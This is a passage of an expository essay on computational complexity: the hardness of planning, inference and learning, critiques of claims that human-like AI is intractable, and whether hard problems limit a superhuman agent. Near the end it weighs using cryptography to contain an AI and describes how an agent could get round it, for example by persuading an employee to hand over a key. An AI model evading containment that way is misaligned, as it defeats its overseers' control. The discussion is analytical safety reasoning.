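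The difficulty of planning can depend on whether the agent needs the best plan or just one that works. An agent can easily rearrange stacks of blocks by putting every block on the table and then building the new stacks from the bottom up, but finding the plan with the fewest moves is NP-hard.

### Acting on incomplete information

A Markov decision process is the standard model of actions with uncertain results. Each action leads from the current state to various next states with known probabilities and rewards. An agent that always sees the state can find the best policy by working backwards. It finds the best last action for each state, then the best second-to-last action given those, and so on. This takes polynomial time in the number of states, but that number can be very large, since 50 true-or-false conditions make about 10¹⁵ states.

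The problem gets harder when the agent can't see the state, and harder again when several agents each see something different.

| Situation | Classification | Polynomial-time method |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, visible state | P-complete (among the hardest problems in P) | exists |
| One agent, hidden state, limited steps | PSPACE-complete | impossible if P ≠ PSPACE |
| Two agents with separate observations, limited steps | NEXP-complete | impossible |
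| One agent, hidden state, unlimited steps | undecidable | impossible, as is any slower method |

A mechanic can hear an engine but can't see the worn part inside it, so the best next test may depend on the results of all the earlier ones. If each test has two possible results, 20 tests can produce about a million sequences of results, and a complete policy needs an action for each. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy in such cases is PSPACE-complete.

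An agent could consider only policies short enough to write down. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best of these is a problem in a complexity class that lies within PSPACE and is probably smaller. But the problem is still NP-hard, and even calculating the average reward of one given small policy is hard.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that if the agent can take any number of steps, no program can answer every instance correctly, however long it runs. In outline, the agent's actions spell out a record of a computer program's run, and the environment checks the record at random in ways the agent can't see. The agent can reach its goal with high probability only if the program eventually stops. A general method for choosing policies could therefore be used to determine which programs stop, and no method can do that for all programs.

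#### Two agents that can't confer

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied agents that share a reward but make separate observations, such as robots on the same football team. Even with two agents and a limited number of steps, finding the best policies is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It contains EXP, so the time hierarchy theorem rules out a polynomial-time method without relying on an unproven conjecture.

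The proof uses a puzzle in which two agents must tile a huge square board so that neighbouring tiles match. Thirty bits are enough to specify a side of about a billion squares, so a tiny description can define a board of about 10¹⁸ squares. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent. Like suspects questioned in separate rooms, the agents must each name the tile that belongs on their square without conferring. They are penalised if their answers clash, and they can be sure of avoiding every penalty only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the entire board beforehand.

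The problem is hard because the agents can't share what they observe. In the version where the two agents' observations together reveal the state, exchanging them at every step would reduce the problem to the one in the first row of the table, which can be solved in polynomial time. A team of AI copies with fast, reliable communication would therefore avoid much of the difficulty that robots out of radio contact would face.

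### Chess on boards of any size

Chess players can see the whole position, but they must plan against an opponent. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n-by-n board is EXP-complete.

Exponential time is enough because a program can list every position. Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements, each with either side to move. The program marks the positions where White has delivered checkmate. It then works backwards, marking every position from which White can move to a marked one, or from which all Black's moves lead to marked ones, until it finds no more.

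To show that no polynomial-time method exists, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from a game, already known to be EXP-complete, in which two players take turns changing the values of true-or-false variables. They translated it into chess positions where walls of blocked pieces leave narrow channels, and moving a piece along a channel changes a variable.

The result holds only because games can last for exponentially many moves, as the variables switch back and forth. If a version of the fifty-move rule ended every game after a polynomial number of moves, a program could explore the game one line at a time with polynomial memory. The problem would then be in PSPACE, and showing that it had no polynomial-time method would again require an unproved assumption.

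The theorem also does not limit play on the ordinary board, which has a fixed number of positions, between 10⁴⁴ and 10⁴⁵. In principle, a finite table could list the best move in each, though it would be too large for anyone to build.

### Working out causes from evidence

An agent that can't see the state has to infer it. Suppose a delivery van is late. Snow falls on 10% of days, the van breaks down on 20%, and neither affects the other. The table shows how likely each combination of snow and breakdown is, and how often the van is late when it occurs. The last column is the product of the two.

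| Snow | Breakdown | Chance of this combination | Chance of being late | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.036 |
| yes | no | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.048 |
| no | yes | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.144 |
| yes | yes | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The van is late on 24.6% of days, and on 6.6% of days it is late and there is snow. If the van is late, the chance of snow is 0.066 ÷ 0.246, or 27%. If the driver then reports a breakdown, the chance of snow falls to 0.018 ÷ 0.162, or 11%, because the breakdown already explains the delay. Snow and breakdowns are independent, but once the agent knows the van is late, evidence about one changes the probability of the other, so the agent can't consider them separately.

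A table of every combination of possible causes, each either present or absent, has four rows for two causes, about a billion for thirty, and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Some Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables linked by how they depend on one another, allow shortcuts. If each variable depends only on the one before it, as in a chain, the agent can work through them one at a time instead of listing every combination.

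Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute probabilities in every Bayesian network unless P equals NP. His proof turns a logical formula into a network. A fair coin sets each variable of the formula to true or false, and each clause becomes a variable that depends on three coins. A final variable is true when all the clauses are true. For example, if five of a formula's eight settings satisfy it, the final variable is true with probability 5/8. For any formula, this probability is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

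A rough answer would usually be good enough for an agent, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Suppose an alarm goes off if 100 random coin tosses, one for each variable in a formula, satisfy the formula, or if a fault occurs, which has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. If the alarm has gone off and the formula is unsatisfiable, there must have been a fault. If the formula is satisfiable, the chance that the tosses satisfied it was at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is far higher than the chance of a fault. Once the alarm has gone off, the probability of a fault is therefore either 100% or almost zero, and anybody who can estimate it to within 49 percentage points knows whether the formula is satisfiable. Simulating the alarm many times wouldn't help, because it might go off only once in 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

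### Learning from examples

In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what it means for a machine to learn a kind of rule efficiently. The learner sees random examples that some unknown rule of that kind has labelled yes or no. It must produce a rule that is probably almost right, for instance one with a 99% chance of being wrong on at most 5% of new cases. It must do this in polynomial time, no matter which rule labelled the examples or how often each example occurs.

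Learning in this sense can need surprisingly few examples. Suppose a bank approves loans by looking at 100 yes-or-no facts about the applicant. Each fact must be yes, must be no, or doesn't matter, which allows 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible rules. The number of examples that is enough is

(ln(number of rules) + ln(1 ÷ chance of failure)) ÷ permitted error

which here is (110 + 4.6) ÷ 0.05, or about 2,300. A rule that is wrong more than 5% of the time has a chance of at most 0.95²³⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁵², of fitting all 2,300 examples. Even with 5 × 10⁴⁷ rules to choose from, it is very unlikely that any bad rule survives.

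The learner still has to find a rule that fits. This is easy for the bank, which starts with every possible requirement and crosses out each one that some approved applicant failed to meet. For other kinds of rule, finding one that fits is the hard part.

#### A network with three nodes

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three nodes is NP-complete. Two nodes each add up the weights of the inputs that are present and switch on if the total reaches a threshold. The third node answers yes only if both others are on. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds gives the right answer on every training example.

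The proof uses another NP-complete problem. A teacher has a list of trios of pupils and wants to divide the class into two groups so that no trio ends up entirely in one group. The network has one input for each pupil, and its training examples are:

- With no pupils present, the right answer is yes.
- With any one pupil present, the right answer is no.
- With any trio from the list present, the right answer is yes.

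Both nodes must be on when nobody is present, so neither threshold can be above zero. Each single pupil must switch off at least one node, and the teacher puts the pupil in that node's group. If all three members of a trio were in the same group, each would have a weight below that node's threshold. Their total would be lower still, so the trio would switch the node off and the network would give the wrong answer. The teacher can therefore get a valid division from any weights that fit every example, and any valid division gives suitable weights.

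However, a different machine can fit these examples without any search. It has an extra input for every pair of pupils. It starts at ½, subtracts 1 for each pupil present, adds 1 for each pair present, and answers yes if the result is positive. An empty room gives ½, a single pupil gives −½, and a trio, which contains three pairs, gives ½ − 3 + 3 = ½. Every answer is correct, but the machine doesn't show the teacher how to divide the class. Blum and Rivest's theorem concerns fitting one particular small network, and developers can choose a larger one.

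#### Rules that hide like secret codes

Cryptography sets a limit that a larger network can't avoid. Suppose a cipher with a secret 128-bit key produces the labels. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, so by the same formula about 1,900 examples would be enough for a learner with unlimited time. But a good cipher's output looks random to anyone without the key, so a fast learner that predicted the labels would have broken the cipher. Michael Kearns and Valiant used this argument in 1989 to show that learning some quite simple classes of rule is as hard as breaking well-known codes, whatever form the learner's own rule takes.

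This limit depends on the codes being secure, which nobody has proved and which requires more than P ≠ NP.

#### Why large networks learn anyway

These results are consistent with companies training networks with many billions of weights, because the hardness proofs concern the worst case, and nobody trains a network on examples built from a teacher's puzzle or a secret cipher. Training usually adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error, and it doesn't have to find the smallest network or fit every example.

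Real data also has structure. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) gives the example of convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. This design builds in an assumption about pictures that works well for photographs. Computer scientists call such an assumption an inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no inductive bias is best for all possible data, but a learner only needs one that suits the data it will encounter.

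### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that theory rules out what AI companies are attempting. The group of cognitive scientists, computer scientists and philosophers says it has proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

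Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with what people might do in them. The data has no errors, and she may use any method of machine learning, present or future. Her program has to choose a human-like behaviour only slightly more often than chance would, and she knows that some program of acceptable size can do this. She needs only a modest probability of finding such a program. They call this task AI-by-Learning.

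Their proof connects it to a problem named Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, somebody receives samples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program below a given size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to decide which. It sounds easy, but it is intractable by a 2022 theorem of Shuichi Hirahara. The proof then runs as follows:

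1. Suppose a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples. Repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If not, there is almost certainly none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's theorem, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.

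Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys" that seem human only when tests aren't rigorous enough, and argue that these systems must be wrong in exponentially many situations.

#### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy objects to the second step. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies that method to the data Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, which can be almost anything a program can generate quickly. Both kinds of data are called D, but a method could work on human behaviour and fail on the other data.

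If D paired photos with their labels, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, yet a convolutional network learned to do so in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because satisfiability is NP-complete. Some formulas are easy, such as those whose clauses all have two conditions.

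Van Rooij and colleagues argued that the real task must be at least as hard as their version, because their ideal conditions make their version easier. But their version also requires a method to cope with almost any data, which makes it much harder, and nobody has shown which effect is larger. Their low standard for success also weakens their argument, because language models already predict the next word of human-written text far better than chance. Defenders of the theorem could reply that it concerns what happens as situations become more complex, but they would then need evidence that human behaviour becomes unpredictable in the way the proof requires.

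#### Attempts to repair it

A better proof would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour, and not just some possible data, is hard to learn. One approach would use the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including ciphers, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy doubts that this would be enough. If the data includes the intermediate steps, learning may be much easier. If the data leaves out a secret key, predicting the result is impossible, but this is of little interest because other people can't predict it either.

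Guerzhoy's reply to the original argument appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the argument. In a workshop paper that year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) restates what the proof does establish, which is that under standard assumptions, some data that a program can generate quickly is impossible to learn quickly. Researchers in Valiant's field have known this since the 1980s. The assumptions include P ≠ NP and the stronger claim that randomness doesn't make NP problems easy.

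Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP than accept such a coincidence, but it is simpler to doubt that producing them is intractable. Evolution is only a partial answer to van Rooij and colleagues, because it had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and it didn't learn from samples of human behaviour.

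Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human-like AI intractable, and doesn't claim to have proved it possible. Even a valid proof of intractability would apply only to imitating people, because a program succeeds at AI-by-Learning when it does what people would do. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without playing like a person, and a machine that finds a proof no mathematician would have thought of fails Dr. Ingenia's test on that problem.

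## Whether hard problems limit a superhuman agent

A machine has to plan, infer and learn even if it doesn't think like a person. The proofs that these problems are hard apply to every agent, however intelligent. From this, some people conclude that superhuman machines would be much less powerful than others fear or hope.

In August 2005, members of SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, argued about whether hard problems would limit such an AI. Phil Goetz claimed that more intelligent thinking means reasoning with more knowledge or more layers of abstraction, and that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of things the thinker considers. He concluded that people could stop an AI from outthinking them by giving it a tenth or a hundredth of a human's computing power. Chris Paget replied that the AI might learn to use its computing power far more efficiently than a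 brain does. Särelä (2005), in *Re: Complexity tells us to maybe not fear UFAI* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), pointed out that Paget was assuming the AI's problems have efficient solutions, and that many interesting problems are NP-hard.

A later version of the argument concerns self-improvement. Laying out a circuit and managing a computer's memory involve forms of the round-trip problem and of graph colouring, which is equivalent to the exam timetable problem. Both problems are NP-hard, so an AI that redesigned its own hardware and software might soon gain very little from more effort.

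Keith Adams made the broadest claim in April 2026. In his Pebblebed essay, he writes that people's natural computing goals are "boxed in on all sides by hard problems", and that a superintelligence would find itself in the same box. Put in steps, the argument from hardness goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the problems an agent has to solve are hard in their general form.
2. No agent can solve a hard problem unless it is small.
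3. The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger problems than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards don't add up to much over time.
6. So a superhuman agent would make little difference to the world.

Gwern sets out a longer version of the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* to reject it, and argues that it fails if any one of its premises is false. Adams says only that no entity has the godlike command of information that many scenarios assume, and doesn't go as far as the argument's conclusion.

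### What more computing power buys

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, and the largest problem a machine can solve today has size n. Next year it can solve a problem of size m that needs ten times as much compute. If the compute needed is 2ⁿ, then 2^m = 10 × 2ⁿ, so m = n + log₂ 10, or about n + 3.3. If it is 2^√n, the square root of the size rises by about 3.3 instead. If it is n³, the size is multiplied by the cube root of 10, or about 2.15.

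| Cost of size n | Today | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 103 | 117 | 133 |
| 2^√n | 100 | 177 | 708 | 1,868 |
| n³ | 100 | 215 | 4,642 | 215,443 |

Problems can therefore stay hard even while resources grow exponentially. Ten years of such growth would let the packing program that tries every possibility handle only 33 more items.

A better algorithm can help as much as many years of growth in computing power. Replacing a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes about 1.5ⁿ raises the manageable size from 100 variables to 171. With the slower algorithm, computing power would have to grow tenfold every year for 21 years to achieve the same. If an agent's intelligence helps it on hard problems, it will probably be by finding better algorithms, where they exist.

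The arithmetic also undermines Goetz's proposal. If the computation needed really doubles with every added item, an AI with a hundredth of a person's computing power falls behind by fewer than seven items. With growth that steep, even a huge advantage or handicap in computing power makes little difference.

### Most instances aren't the worst ones

The first premise relies on proofs about the worst case. SAT solvers, the programs used to solve satisfiability problems, show that ordinary problems can be far easier than the worst case. When every condition in a clause but one has failed, the last one has to hold. Setting one variable can therefore fix another, which fixes a third. In a formula that describes a real machine or schedule, a single guess may settle thousands of variables.

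Gwern quotes a 2012 study in which a planning program translated a satellite problem with 989,250 possible actions into a formula with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses. The program then found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a guess. Trying every combination of values for the variables would have taken 2 to the power of 19.9 million steps. Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, but that fact is almost no help in predicting how hard this instance would be.

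Much smaller formulas can be too hard for the same kind of program. One, with only 2,450 variables, encodes the claim that 50 pigeons can fit in 49 holes with no two sharing a hole. This is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the style of reasoning behind most SAT solvers needs exponentially many steps to establish it. A program that can count settles it at once. The difficulty depends on the method, so an agent with several methods has a better chance of finding one that suits the instance.

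Random formulas are a harder case because they have no designer whose habits a solver could exploit. A formula with 100 variables and 300 randomly chosen clauses is almost always satisfiable, and one with 600 almost never is. The hardest formulas lie near the crossover, at about 4.26 clauses per variable, so testers of SAT solvers take their random examples from there.

#### Five possible worlds

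Average-case complexity theory studies how hard a problem is on instances that some efficient process generates at random. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP would make any problem in NP hard on average, so average-case hardness is a separate question from P versus NP. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and theorists still can't rule out any of them.

| World | What is true there | What it means for a superhuman agent |
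|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something almost as useful | It can find nearly any answer that it can check |
| Heuristica | Hard instances exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving one | It hardly ever meets one |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to generate, but not together with their solutions | It meets hard problems, yet no cipher with a short key can keep it out |
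| Minicrypt | People can generate hard instances whose solutions they know | People who already share a secret key can keep it out |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption also works | Strangers can agree on a secret while it listens |

Most cryptographers work on the assumption that we live in Cryptomania. A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out only Algorithmica. In Heuristica, the argument from hardness would have almost no force, since an agent would almost never encounter a hard instance. Adams also suggests deliberately using hard problems to contain an AI. P ≠ NP isn't enough for this, because someone must be able to generate a hard problem together with its solution, which is possible only in Minicrypt or Cryptomania.

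### Near enough

Hardness proofs often concern finding the exact best answer, but an agent can usually use one that is slightly worse. Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. By June 2003, three months later, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, according to Eurasia Review. His route was therefore at most 69 units longer than the shortest possible, a difference of less than a hundredth of one per cent and about twice the average distance between consecutive stops. Closing that gap took another eleven months, but a delivery company could have used the route as soon as he found it.

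For the travelling salesman problem, Gwern mentions an exact solution for 85,900 points from a chip design and a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible by 2007. So chip layout may be NP-hard without slowing chip designers much. The same goes for memory management, where compilers routinely colour graphs well enough without looking for the perfect colouring.

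How close an agent can get to the best solution varies greatly from problem to problem. For towns on a flat map, polynomial-time algorithms can find a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest, though smaller percentages take longer. If the distances can be arbitrary numbers, even guaranteeing a tour at most a thousand times as long as the shortest is NP-hard.

#### The limit for Max-Cut

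Max-Cut, the teacher's problem of putting as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite teams, lies between those extremes. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published the best known method in 1995. It gives every pupil a direction in a space with many dimensions and scores each pair of rivals from 0, if they point the same way, to 1, if they point in opposite directions. A polynomial-time program can find the directions with the highest total score. That total is at least the number of rival pairs separated by the best real division, because a real division is an arrangement that uses only two opposite directions.

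A random flat cut through the middle then splits the pupils into two teams. It separates two rivals who are 134 degrees apart with a probability of 134/180, or 74.4%. The score for that pair is 0.847. Dividing the probability by the score gives 0.878, and no other angle gives a lower ratio. On average, the cut therefore separates at least 87.8% as many rival pairs as the best division does.

*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) records that older proofs showed Max-Cut to be NP-hard only for guarantees above 16/17, or 94.1%, of the optimum. An algorithm that guaranteed 90% was therefore conceivable even if P ≠ NP. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October showed that any guarantee above 87.8% is NP-hard. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) also uses the conjecture to derive a limit for networks where each member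 has at most a fixed number of connections. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explained that a proof would identify the best algorithm for every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, such as the seating wishes of wedding guests.

If P ≠ NP, no future agent will have a fast method for Max-Cut with a better guarantee than the 87.8% of the 1995 method. This is a real limit on superintelligence, but it applies only to guarantees. For a particular class of pupils, the 1995 method often does better than 87.8%, and an agent that tries several methods may find the best division, even though it can't guarantee that it always will.

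Extra time doesn't necessarily help with guarantees either. Suppose a program only has to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which some fixed share of the clauses must be false. Brunner and colleagues show that if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true and the share is small enough, even this task takes more than 2^(m^0.99) steps for a formula with m clauses.

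Like *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* recommends approximation. It argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, partly because an agent can use heuristics and approximations. A reader objects that each approximation adds uncertainty, which accumulates. If a plan has ten stages and each achieves 87.8% of what the stage before made possible, the whole plan achieves only 27%. This is a fair objection to long plans that nobody can check along the way, but an agent that can inspect each stage and redo the bad ones can do better than 27%.

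### Solving a different problem

Protein folding used to be a favourite example of a barrier. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Ramez Naam, who also relied on rising difficulty to argue that self-improvement would fizzle out, wrote that important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult. If each amino acid in a chain of 100 has three possible positions, the chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, conceivable shapes. Theorists have proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard even in simplified models where the chain lies on a grid.

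In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. It used patterns learned from the known structures of other proteins instead of searching through possible shapes for the one with the lowest energy. It also compared each protein's amino acid sequence with related sequences from other species, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. It was less accurate for proteins with few known relatives.

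AlphaFold's success is consistent with the hardness proofs, because biologists never needed a method that works for every possible chain. Real proteins fold in seconds or less, so they can't be going through 10⁴⁷ shapes, and evolution has presumably weeded out most chains that don't fold reliably. The problem biologists needed to solve was therefore easier than the one in the proofs. Naam's example now weakens his argument, though that would have been hard to know in advance.

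An agent can also change its surroundings until the problem becomes easy. Gwern gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person until somebody paints lines on the floor. He also cites a maxim that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to John von Neumann, which is to predict whatever is stable and control whatever isn't. This is a strong reply only when the agent, rather than somebody else, chooses the problem.

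### Constant factors and small leads

Complexity classes ignore constant factors, so two agents can face the same exponential growth in the number of steps and still perform very differently. A person who checks one selection per second can finish the packing problem for 11 items in an hour. A computer that is a billion times as fast can finish it for 41. If the number of steps grew as n³ instead, the same speedup would let the computer handle sizes a thousand times as large. Still, 41 items is more than most people pack, and once a machine can handle the sizes that come up in practice, it hardly matters how steeply the running time rises beyond them.

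Constant factors can also make a theoretical advantage worthless, as they do for the subexponential 3-SAT algorithms. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, show that OpenAI's general bound depends heavily on a constant that OpenAI didn't state. The bound starts to beat trying every setting at about 10³² variables if the constant is 2, but at about 10¹²⁶ if it is 3. Asymptotic results therefore show neither that an agent will fail on the problems it meets nor that a new algorithm will help it.

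#### Winning by a little

The argument from hardness also relies on small differences in performance bringing small differences in reward, which may not happen in a contest. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose chess rating peaked at 2882, with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. Generalised chess is EXP-complete, and neither player comes anywhere near perfect play, but the rating formula still gives the program an expected score of 94% in a single game. If it wins each game with that probability, it wins a five-game match 99.8% of the time.

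Businesses can work the same way. A shipping company that plans its routes 1 or 2% more efficiently than its rivals may have a decisive advantage if its profit margin is only a few per cent. Small gains also compound. An agent that ends every month with 1% more than its rival, and reinvests it, has more than three times as much after ten years. Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that robots would only need imperfect heuristics that are better than ours to defeat humanity, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

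The reply has a weakness too, because a lead over rivals helps only in competition with them. A disease doesn't become easier to cure, or the weather easier to forecast, because one research group is ahead of another. Success in such work depends on the size of problem the agent can handle, so the table applies in full. Predicting that a superintelligence will win every contest is therefore much safer than predicting that it will solve every scientific problem.

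It is unclear how many scientific problems are like this. In the comments on *10 quick takes about AGI*, a reader suggests that intelligence ultimately comes down to trying possibilities, as evolution does, so the explosion in their number sets a soft limit. The reply is that people design engines and processors with very little trial and error, while evolution never produced them in billions of years. Nathan Myhrvold, a former technology chief at Microsoft, once argued that people who work on computationally hard mathematics need never fear for their jobs. But his examples of what AI could already do were chess and Go, which are hard in exactly the same sense, and AI systems now also prove major theorems. So far, people who predicted that a particular kind of work was too hard for machines have mostly confused the difficulty of the general problem with the difficulty of the cases people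 care about.

### Codes, where somebody picks the hard cases

Cryptography takes away the agent's escape routes one by one. The designer of a cipher chooses the problem, and a random key makes each instance about as hard as any other. An answer that is 99% right may be worthless. Learning from examples doesn't help either, because a good cipher has none of the regularities that AlphaFold found in proteins. (TechRadar's *Is AI a threat to our current encryption standards?* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited AlphaFold as evidence that ordinary computers may solve most problems people thought required quantum ones. Proteins and ciphers differ too much for the example to carry over.)

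Searching for an encryption key is an unusual case in which exponential difficulty clearly outpaces exponential growth in computing power. Suppose an attacker can try 2⁸⁰ keys a year and that this number grows tenfold annually. After about 14 years, the attacker can try every 128-bit key within a year. If the defender switches to 256-bit keys, which take only slightly more work to use, the attacker has to wait another 39 years.

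That calculation assumes that trying every key is the best attack, and attackers have often found something better. In 2022 two researchers broke SIKE, a scheme that the US standards agency NIST was considering for protection against quantum computers. Interesting Engineering's *Decades-old math theorem cracks US government encryption algorithm* reports that they needed less than an hour on one ordinary computer and a theorem from 1997. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed an attack on another candidate, HAWK, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped to find, and NIST dropped it, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*

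#### The attack on lattices

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two cryptographic standards that NIST adopted in 2024, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is thought to be very difficult. To keep keys short, the standards use "structured" lattices, which have extra symmetry. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by Claude, that exploits this structure. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that if designers scale the problem up in a certain way, the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial, which is far below exponential. Anthropic also published Lean versions of the main claims.

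This method doesn't put anyone's messages at risk. Breaking even the smallest versions of the standards with it would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) says the necessary computer would contain many more atoms than the observable universe. At real key sizes, older attacks are much faster.

The result still matters for the argument from hardness because it concerns how the difficulty grows. A defender normally answers faster computers with longer keys. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that, according to a review group of cryptographers, the standards' security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than people believed as keys get longer. The group expects somebody to improve the attack soon. It recommends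 combining schemes that use different kinds of mathematics, so that one discovery can't break everything.

Three companion papers by Anthropic strengthened its confidence in lattices without the extra structure. Lattices also have theoretical support. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi lists an August 2026 result that finding even a roughly nearest point is hard. But this result again concerns only the worst case, and ciphers need random instances to be hard, usually with a looser standard of nearness. Nobody has proved that any practical cipher is secure.

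Adams writes that serious people are mostly not worried that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete. That still seems right for cryptography as a whole, but the record of the past few years suggests more caution about any one scheme, because a cipher is safe only if the problem it relies on really is hard. A superhuman mathematician would be good at discovering that a problem is easier than the designers thought.

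#### Going round the wall

A system that uses a secure cipher can still be insecure. Gwern lists US National Security Agency methods revealed by Edward Snowden's leaks, including intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware bugs, tapping fibre-optic cables, stealing keys and installing back doors in software. None of these requires factoring a large number. In the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, its writer expects some ciphers to withstand even a superintelligence but doubts that this would protect their users.

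Using hard problems to contain an AI has the same weakness. Encryption can stop an agent from reading a file without the key, but not from persuading an employee to hand over the key or doing harm with files it is allowed to read. Adams admits that he has no exact translation of cryptography into AI safety. Hard problems could still be useful as components of a system that also has other safeguards.

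### Proving that nothing is better

Hardness also limits an agent that has to prove no better answer exists. In the Swedish problem, the researchers had to prove that no other route was shorter. A simple lower bound is easy to find. Each town has one leg in and one leg out, so no tour can be shorter than half the total of every town's two shortest connections. Raising the lower bound to the length of the best known tour is difficult, and it took most of the 85 years of processing.

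Even if somebody handed a superintelligence the shortest tour in a traveling salesman problem, it might not be able to prove in general that no shorter one exists. Most theorists believe that for problems like this, some true statements of the form "there is no shorter tour" have no short proof of the ordinary kind. If they are right, greater intelligence would not help on those instances, because even the shortest proof is too long to write down.

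How much this matters depends on whether anyone needs the proof. Aircraft makers, for example, want to know that a control program has no dangerous state, not just that nobody has found one. Delivery companies can do without such a proof. For important systems, Eurasia Review suggests the sensible compromise of reporting the plan with a bound that others can check, so that the person in charge knows how much the plan could still be improved.

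### Which older claims relied on the disproved hypothesis

The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October led to dramatic headlines. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports Anthropic's estimate that more than 800 papers assumed the hypothesis.

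Most of those bounds still follow, almost unchanged, from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, but Brunner and colleagues give an example of one that doesn't. Suppose a network has k rows of k people, and the task is to pick one person from each row so that all of them know one another. Trying every choice takes kᵏ steps. The old hypothesis implied that nobody could reduce this to 2ᵏ or even 1,000ᵏ, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis is too weak to imply this.

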